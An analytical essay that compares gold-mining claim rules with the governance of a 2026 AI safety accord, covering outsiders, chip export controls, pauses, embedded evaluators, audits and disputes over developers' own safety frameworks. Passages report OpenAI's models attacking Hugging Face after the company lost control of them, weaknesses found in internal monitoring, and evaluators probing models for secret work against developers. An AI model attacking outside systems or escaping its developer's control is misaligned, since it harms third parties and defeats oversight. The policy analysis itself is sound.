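McDowell's chapter in Cole and Ostrom, which draws on the anthropologist David Cleary, describes how discoverers of gold in the Brazilian Amazon in the 1980s marked out claims for newcomers and took about 10 per cent of what they earned. Miners called the discoverer the *dono da fofoca*, or "owner of the rush". Usually, the earliest arrivals settled near the discoverer's own claim and paid, but later ones worked farther away and refused, and soon everyone stopped paying. John Sutter's fee in California had collapsed in much the same way in 1848.

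The claims themselves survived. Cleary suggests that if a newcomer had seized one, labourers wouldn't have worked for him, stores wouldn't have given him credit and neighbours wouldn't have lent him fuel. A newcomer depended on the people already there but could manage without the discoverer.

When American miners drove Native American, Spanish-speaking and Chinese miners off California's goldfields by force, the state helped them. Its first legislature made foreign miners pay $20 a month for a licence and allowed anyone who didn't pay to be evicted. Hired miners earned about $6 a day soon afterwards, so the licence cost more than three days' pay. According to Umbeck, the legislature repealed the tax in 1850 and restored it in 1852 at $3 a month. He thinks the lower rate mattered little. But the state also reimbursed miners for what he calls defending themselves against Indians.

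Miners sometimes excluded outsiders in their codes. In the gold camps Limbaugh studied at Bannack, Montana, and Boise Basin, Idaho, most early codes allowed only American citizens to hold claims, and some shut out anyone who didn't live locally. Local miners at Mount Kare in Papua New Guinea also restricted outsiders. They let highlanders from farther away work only in abandoned holes and didn't let white people dig at all.

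Other attempts to keep newcomers out usually failed. Some Californians told new arrivals that every claim was taken, but according to McDowell, this didn't work for long. Excluding foreigners and Native Americans probably worked better because American miners outnumbered them and had the state's support.

Even a state could struggle to keep miners out. In 1988 Indonesia used soldiers and police to evict illegal miners from private land, then raided their camps at night and posted policemen in the mine. Years later the miners were back, and a new democratic government was unwilling to crack down on them. One mining company, Aurora Gold, left the country in January 2001 with a loss of $42 million.

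### One outsider and six members

The earlier gold example can show how an outsider affects a group that limits its labour. In that example, *L* units of labour earn a total rent of *L* × (16 − *L*) ounces, so six members who limit their combined labour to 8 units share 64 ounces, or about 10.7 each.

An outsider then arrives and sees the members using 8 units. By adding *x* units, the outsider earns *x* × (8 − *x*) ounces, which peaks at 16 ounces when *x* is 4. Total labour is now 12 units, so the members' rent falls to 8 × (16 − 12), or 32 ounces. Each member earns about 5.3 ounces, half as much as before and a third of what the outsider earns.

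The members can't fix this by choosing a different joint limit, because 8 units is still the best total for them as a group if the outsider always adjusts to what they do. But any one of them can do better by leaving. The table shows what happens if they leave one at a time, while those who remain keep to their original shares and everyone else chooses the effort that is best for themselves.

| Members still holding back | Each member earns | Each person outside earns |
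|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.3 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 0 | – | 4.0 |

Each member earns more by leaving, however many have already left. The first to leave raises its income from 5.3 ounces to 9.7, and the last from 2.8 to 4.0. But once all six have left, each earns less than the 5.3 ounces it earned when they all stayed.

The members can still threaten to race if anyone leaves, but a race would now lose each of them only 1.3 ounces a period, down from 5.4. They also gain less by cheating, so whether the agreement becomes harder to keep depends on how the outsider responds. If the outsider cuts back as soon as a member cheats, the agreement holds only if next period's income is worth at least 0.77 of this period's, up from 0.67 before the outsider came. If the outsider carries on as before, 0.57 is enough.

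Perhaps the members could persuade the outsider to join. An equal share of the 64 ounces would be about 9, which wouldn't persuade someone already earning 16. If they offered slightly more than 16, they would have nearly 48 left, or about 8 each, and everyone would be better off. But every other stranger would then have a reason to come and ask for a similar deal, and each member would notice that the newcomer was earning twice as much for the same restraint.

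### Who stayed outside the September 2026 accord

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House lunch where other executives agreed to the September 2026 accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither company signed. Neither seems to have publicly explained why. Both companies made the White House commitments of 2023 and publish safety frameworks, so not signing the accord doesn't show that they reject voluntary commitments in general.

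No Chinese or European developer signed either. Zuckerberg got the idea for the accord while talking to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. He circulated a draft, and Huang helped win the lunch guests' support. Zuckerberg called it "an accord that the whole industry could come to", but nothing suggests that anyone offered it to companies such as DeepSeek in China or Mistral in France.

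Newcomers to the river bar had a vote on the rule they were expected to follow, but companies outside the accord had no vote on its terms and so have less reason to feel bound by them. Congress could still impose those terms on American outsiders such as Microsoft and Amazon, whether or not they agreed. The signatories wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", as Rugaber and colleagues report. Such a law would be harder to enforce against a foreign developer that had no American business and put its model online for anyone to download.

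The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, are Chinese and some months behind the best American models. Their developers probably wouldn't catch up during a pause of a few weeks, but they might during a pause of a year.

These developers have published less about safety than most of the accord's signatories. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments and so promised to publish safety frameworks, while DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign. None of the four was among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR counted in December 2025. All four got very low grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, although three of them hadn't answered its survey and may do more than they disclose. The European Union's AI Act applies to Mistral and to Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe, even if they are outside the accord.

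Outsiders can also get older capabilities cheaply. In its study of falling AI prices, Epoch AI estimated that scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, roughly 750 times less. These figures cover only running a model. Training one still takes a great deal of money and computing power, but once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can run it without paying for its training.

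Suppose the six signatories vet every customer before selling access to a model that is good at hacking. Nine months later, a company outside the accord publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The vetting now stops only criminals who can't run the free model. A signatory with a competitor clause might then argue that its safeguards no longer achieve much. The signatories' restraint would still have given software companies nine months to fix the flaws that the model can find, which could be valuable if they used the time.

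### Keeping rivals out by controlling chips

No developer can drive its rivals away as the miners did, but the American government can limit their supply of computing power, as it does by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers got around this by renting time on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, has issued a new rule meant to close that gap. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has required licences for advanced AI chips (GPUs) in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

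The rule could slow some outsiders considerably. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely. Moonshot may still get some licences or find other chips, so the delay could be shorter.

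A developer could pause for longer without losing its lead if its rival were slower. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one and stops work. The Chinese developer would catch up in six months at its usual speed, or in a year if the controls halved that speed. However, neither the rule nor the accord requires any company to use the extra time for safety, so the American developer could keep training and get further ahead.

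This barrier depends entirely on a state. Nvidia could refuse to supply Chinese developers, but it would lose sales, and the other five signatories can't stop another seller from supplying them. So the chip rule gives some support to the view that restraint needs government backing. Washington may be removing one reason for developers who made safety promises to break them, though it isn't enforcing those promises.

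The barrier also needs maintenance, like the guards at the Indonesian mines. Chinese companies could get around the earlier controls by renting chips abroad, and they will presumably look for a way around this one. On 3 December, Congress was weighing stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

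Like California's $20 tax on foreign miners, the chip rule applies by nationality, regardless of conduct. A Chinese developer that tests every model carefully still falls under the rule, just as a Mexican miner who worked his claim every day still owed the tax. The comparison is limited, because the United States has military reasons to restrict chips and refusing a company a licence is very different from driving people out of a camp by force. But if good behaviour can't get a developer any chips, the controls give it no reason to behave well. A licence that depended on safety testing might give it a reason, much as an offer of 16 ounces might bring the outsider into the agreement in the gold example.

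### Safety rules that also keep out competitors

Safety rules can protect established companies from new ones, even if nobody intends it. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, argues that Amodei's call for a slowdown, which the leaders of several rival companies endorsed, helped the largest developers present themselves as the obvious choice to write AI safety rules. Smaller competitors would face compliance costs that the large ones could absorb. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general, from both parties, urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding leading companies from competition.

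The point about costs doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Suppose an outside audit costs $10 million a year. Anthropic takes in that much in less than an hour and a half at its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with revenue of $50 million a year would have to spend a fifth of that revenue on the audit.

For now, the accord doesn't impose this burden on small companies because it covers only the six that signed. If anything, it puts the signatories at a slight disadvantage, since they, unlike their rivals, have agreed to pay for auditors. California's Senate Bill 53 also largely avoids the problem by limiting its main duties to developers with large revenues. The worry would be much more serious if Congress turned the accord's four layers into a licence that every developer needed before training a model.

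Exempting small companies is also risky, because a small company can have a dangerous model. With very little revenue, it could download an open-weight model, remove the safeguards and train it further for hacking. A rule that applied only above a certain level of dangerous capability would cover this company but not a start-up that makes a harmless translation tool. But that rule would be harder to administer, since someone would have to test a model to find out whether it is above that level.

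Who writes the rules also matters. The miners without claims who voted on district codes had an obvious interest in leaving room for newcomers. If only leading developers draft AI rules, none of the drafters has a similar interest. Their rules may still be sound, but legislators should be more suspicious of a rule that costs every company the same, however dangerous its models are.

Mistral has complained that a few companies decide in private what is safe. That complaint is partly about the power to cut users off, which open-weight models do limit. When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the suspension could have cut off a hospital abroad that relied on the model. If the hospital had been running its own copy of a Mistral model, no order to the developer could have switched it off.

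The same independence is a drawback when a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic could take Fable 5 out of service, but Mistral can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and some users will remove the safeguards it built in. Mistral's argument is therefore most convincing for models well behind the frontier, whose abilities and dangers people already understand, and least convincing for a model that might be the first to give its users some dangerous new ability, since Mistral couldn't undo a mistaken release.

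### A pause that depends on foreign rivals

Several leading developers would deal with outsiders by pausing only if every other major developer pauses too. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken roughly this position by the summer of 2026, and they wanted Chinese developers included. But none of the executives who backed Amodei's September call to pace frontier development could speak for a Chinese company.

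A conditional pause protects a careful developer from losing its place because nobody has to stop until everybody does, whereas a competitor clause applies only after a developer has adopted a safeguard. However, a single refusal can keep a conditional pause from ever starting. If a pause needs three developers and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is 73%. If it needs eight, the chance is 43%.

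The longer a pause is meant to last, the more developers have to join it. If American developers were six months ahead of Chinese ones, they could pause for three months on their own and still be ahead. A two-year pause would have to include everyone who could reach the frontier within two years, and some of those companies may not exist yet. Developers that insist on Chinese participation before any pause are therefore asking for more than a short pause needs, at least while they have a clear lead over China. The leading American companies would still have to agree with each other, because the gaps between them are much smaller.

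Followers might also slow down a little without agreeing to anything. Some developers use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If the leaders stopped releasing stronger models, these followers would have nothing new to copy and would need to do more of the research themselves. A follower that relied heavily on distillation might hardly gain on the leaders during a pause, while one with good research of its own would gain steadily.

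Chinese developers have reasons to be wary of a joint pause. It would probably keep them in second place for as long as it lasted, and the proposal comes from American companies whose government is trying to cut off China's supply of chips. Late arrivals in the Brazilian gold diggings respected other miners' claims, a practice that also protected their own, but refused to pay a fee that rewarded someone for having come first. A company that is behind could easily see a pause as the same kind of reward for its leading rivals.

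A follower might accept a pause if it got something in return. It has its own reasons to fear an AI disaster, and the leaders could also offer it security research or access to their best models. Chips would probably be worth more to it than either, but American developers can't promise them. Trading chips for a pause would require the US government to grant export licences, and probably the Chinese government to let foreign inspectors check that Chinese developers had stopped.

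## Who detects a breach, settles a dispute and punishes

Foreign inspectors could report a breach, but that alone wouldn't enforce a pause. Enforcement also requires someone to decide whether the developer broke the rule, and someone to punish it if it did. In the mining camps, neighbours noticed breaches, a jury or an arbitrator ruled on them, and the neighbours punished the offender, often just by not defending his claim when a claim jumper arrived.

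### Noticing a breach

Most of the miners' rules were hard to break in secret. Someone who seized a claim had to stand in it and dig, in full view of the people on either side. According to McDowell's chapter in Cole and Ostrom, almost all disputes over claims in California were between neighbours. In the Brazilian diggings of the 1980s, miners often argued about boundaries but hardly ever about who owned a claim, probably because nobody can take over a whole claim unnoticed. The rule that eroded was the limit of one claim per miner, which people could break on paper by inventing a partner.

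A developer can break most of its safety promises without outsiders seeing any sign of it. If it skips testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, the released model looks the same to customers. Rivals can't enter the data centres where developers train models, and employees may use a new model for months before anyone else hears of it.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company works, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo Research has an interest in arguing for embedded evaluators, because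 it wants to do evaluations inside developers. The hack still supports its argument, since OpenAI itself didn't know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it.

Developers' own monitoring has gaps too. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses. METR also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, whose results it published in October 2026. A developer could therefore sincerely report that it had kept a promise when it had not.

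### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Among AI developers, Anthropic has given outsiders the most access. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff members laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly matching what its own risk team uses, and encouraged employees to talk to them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

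Redaction still limited a report published three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR freely shared its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it had announced in October, perhaps because the two rights came under separate agreements.

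Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but the same reason could justify hiding almost anything important about AI research. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would most want to check it.

Redaction had mattered less earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR found that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report. Evaluators may find it harder to publish their evidence as they get closer to commercially valuable secrets, though two reports can't establish a trend.

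OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions.
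- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.
- Transluce will review the tests OpenAI uses to check whether models deceive or manipulate people.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff do not have access comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about.

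Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

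OpenAI has not yet delivered what Altman promised. People noticed within days, partly because the assessors could publish the terms they were working under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. The right is useful because if an evaluator asks for certain records and doesn't get them, readers can learn this and know where to be suspicious. So far, though, the only penalty has been criticism.

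In early December, the six signatories of the September 2026 accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, though the pledge is still voluntary. Some of these auditors may be the signatories' existing evaluators, since OpenAI presents its assessments as meeting the accord and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access. The table compares the arrangements.

| Evaluator | Who pays | What the developer can keep out of a report | Power to stop a release |
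|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Mostly METR's donors | Narrow categories under the October terms; any non-public information in the November assessment | None announced |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | More than with METR, because Accenture has weaker rights to publish | None announced |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing | Confidential information; for Transluce, also any result about an internal-only model | None announced, but a board committee gets Transluce's full report |
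| Auditors under the accord | Presumably the company that hires them | No common rule | None announced |

Of the bodies involved here, OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee comes closest to having the power to stop a release. OpenAI has said that the committee can delay a launch, and Transluce can take a complaint to it directly. A finding by Transluce could therefore delay a release, but only if the committee agreed with it.

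An auditor that wants another contract has a reason to go easy on the client that pays it. Anthropic, which is paying the consulting company Accenture for evaluation, has acknowledged this problem and said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so evaluators paid by developers could soon have far more money than those, like METR, that rely on donors.

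Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't an adequate check either, because it has few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR discloses), and Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point is true, but everyone would notice if Anthropic did so, which gives it a reason not to. The social ties are probably a bigger problem when the evidence is ambiguous. A friend of the company would find it hard to overlook a test that never took place, but could easily give the company the benefit of the doubt about an unclear result.

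### Why scattered punishers need a judge

When miners disagreed about a claim, they usually accepted what an arbitrator or jury decided. In northern Benin, miners almost never appealed a ruling by the other shaft owners and team leaders. The anthropologist Tilo Grätz, whose work McDowell summarises, suggests that a miner who lost could move to another shaft and didn't want to waste time on lawsuits. The principles behind the rulings varied from place to place. In Benin, a miner who struck gold in an abandoned shaft might have to compensate the person who first dug it, whereas Californians never ruled for a compromise between the two sides.

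Economists have modelled why people who punish independently need someone to make such rulings. Suppose a baker supplies two cafés and makes £40 a week from each. The baker can save £60 by sending one of them stale bread. If only the cheated café stops buying for a week, the baker loses £40 and is still £20 ahead. If both stop, the baker loses £80, so the threat of a joint boycott is enough to deter cheating.

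But the cafés may not agree on what counts as stale, if one objects to yesterday's bread and the other only to mould. If each boycotts on its own judgement, the other doesn't know when to join in and the baker doesn't know what to avoid. They need somebody to rule publicly on which bread is unacceptable. This judge needs no power over the baker, because the cafés do the punishing.

The café that got good bread also needs a reason to go without it for a week. In the model, it joins the boycott to show that it still supports the arrangement. If it kept buying, the baker and the other café would conclude that joint boycotts were over, and the baker could then cheat both cafés.

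Suppose good bread is worth £150 a week to this café and costs £100, and that an undeterred baker would send worthless bread one week in five. Buying without protection earns the café an average of £20 a week (0.8 × 150 − 100), so a week's boycott costs it £20. Preventing all the bad bread would be worth £30 a week (0.2 × 150). If the judge agrees with the café about bad bread nine times out of ten, protection is worth £27 a week and the boycott quickly pays for itself. If the judge agrees only one time in a hundred, protection is worth 30p a week and the café would need more than a year to recover the £20.

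People will therefore help to punish only if the judge's rulings usually match what they care about and they expect this to continue. It helps if the rules are public, stable and the same for everyone, and if people can bring new kinds of complaint. The model shows that such an arrangement can last, but not how it could start.

A district code and a miners' jury came fairly close to this, because one set of rules covered the whole district and the people who enforced the rules had usually voted on them. By contrast, each AI developer writes its own safety framework, can change it, and decides what it means. A customer, an employee and an insurer might all be willing to penalise a breach, but each has to decide alone whether one has occurred, without knowing what the others will conclude.

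### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before a model with High capability is released. Critics said that these had to protect against misalignment (harmful behaviour by the model itself) as well as misuse by its users.

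Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the introduction to OpenAI's safety report described the company as "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

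OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can't do much without supervision has fewer chances to cause harm on its own. But a safeguard may never apply if the company must first find an ability that it can't reliably measure. A more cautious company would have assumed that the model had the ability until it could show otherwise. Five months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nothing shows that the disputed safeguards would have prevented the attack, but the attack makes OpenAI's narrow reading look riskier.

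Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking California law with this release, so this account isn't neutral. But the disagreement doesn't depend on the group's word, since OpenAI raised the problem in its own report. The two sides had nobody whose answer they would both accept. Mining codes were also vague, for example about which excuses justified leaving a claim idle, but a jury could settle a particular case.

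Even a clearly worded commitment needs a judge. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. The 50% limit was clear, but xAI could still decide which models it covered.

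Google faced a similar question about what counts as a new model. In its framework, it promises fresh evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that Google had done more tests before the launch. If so, the update may have been safe, but outsiders could not check whether those tests fulfilled the promise.

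A developer that judges its own compliance can get it wrong even when it is honest. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. He may be right, but outsiders would find that easier to believe if someone other than Anthropic had made the decisions.

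Independent auditors would only partly solve this problem. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably conclude that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework demands so little. In the United States, financial auditors check companies against accounting standards that the companies didn't write. An independent nonprofit board writes the standards, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

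Developers could create a weaker version without waiting for Congress. The accord's signatories have already agreed to meet to work out common standards, so they could appoint a panel to publish rulings on disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The panel wouldn't need the power to fine anyone, but its members would have to be independent of the six companies, and the companies would have to agree in advance not to rewrite a disputed rule before the panel had decided the case.

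### Punishing the offender

Cleary thinks that refusal to deal with offenders protected claims in Brazil. Many miners used motor-driven pumps and crushers, so a refusal to lend fuel or spare parts could stop an offender's work. Each person who refused would have given up little, perhaps one customer or a few days' wages.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Seizures were so rare that there were few punishments to observe, and McDowell says nobody can verify Cleary's explanation. Cleary also gives a second explanation, that the offender would have had to face the police and the victim's friends and relatives. In the one violent seizure he describes, a group pistol-whipped a miner and threw him off a large area he had claimed with a faked document. The other miners didn't help him, but Cleary doesn't say whether that was because of the faked document.

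Modern industries provide better evidence about what happens when nobody punishes breaches. American chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of their trade association promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalties.

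Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took data on the toxic releases that American plants had to report to the federal government, weighted the releases by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members. From 1987 to 1996, members improved no faster than non-members, and apparently more slowly.

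The study doesn't measure accidents, and the plants reported their own releases. Still, it is a serious warning for the accord, which also has no penalties. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining a respected programme, and it can benefit from the programme's reputation without changing much if nobody can expel it. The accord's auditors might make this harder, but only if they publish enough for outsiders to tell the signatories apart.

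After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It inspects and grades each plant, using teams that include engineers from other companies. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell sharply over the following years, but federal regulation also became stricter, so the decline can't be attributed to INPO alone.

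Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that peer pressure needed help from the federal regulator. INPO criticised the plant for years and its owner did little. In March 1987, the regulator ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the owner's recovery plan, and the company's leaders left in 1988. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), also thought that it depended on the regulator behind it. But INPO's and the regulator's inspectors both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

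AI developers would find it harder to copy INPO than to copy Responsible Care. Most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so a company lost no customers by showing a visiting engineer how it ran its control room. A developer that let a rival's engineers watch a training run might lose its lead. No American regulator has standing power to shut down a training run the way the nuclear regulator could shut down Peach Bottom.

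Without such a regulator, punishment would have to come from people who do business with the developer. Customers could leave, but they mostly stayed with OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack, and leaving could mean giving up a better model. Employees are more likely than customers to know about a breach, and they are harder to replace. They could refuse to work on a release or resign, but they would risk valuable shares and might not be free to explain why.

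Investors have plenty of power but mixed motives. They would lose money if a skipped test led to a disaster but make money if it only led to an earlier release. Insurers have a clearer interest in caution because they pay for accidents and don't share in the profits from releasing early. They could charge less to developers that got good reports from evaluators, as insurers do in the nuclear industry. But a developer can go uninsured, and no insurer could pay for the largest disasters, so premiums wouldn't fully reflect the danger.

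Cloud providers most resemble the stores in the Brazilian diggings, because developers need computing power to train large models and many rent it. However, the providers earn a great deal from these customers. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, and Google and Microsoft build their own models. A provider that cut off a developer might appear to be protecting an investment or sabotaging a rival.

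A single provider is in the same position as the single café, because the developer could move its work elsewhere, at some cost and delay. Several providers acting together could do much more damage, but they would have to agree on what counted as a breach, and agreeing not to serve a customer could lead to an antitrust suit. Each provider could instead reserve the right in its own contracts to suspend service if a named outside panel finds a serious breach. A developer would probably resist that term, and the first provider to insist on it could lose the contract to one that didn't.
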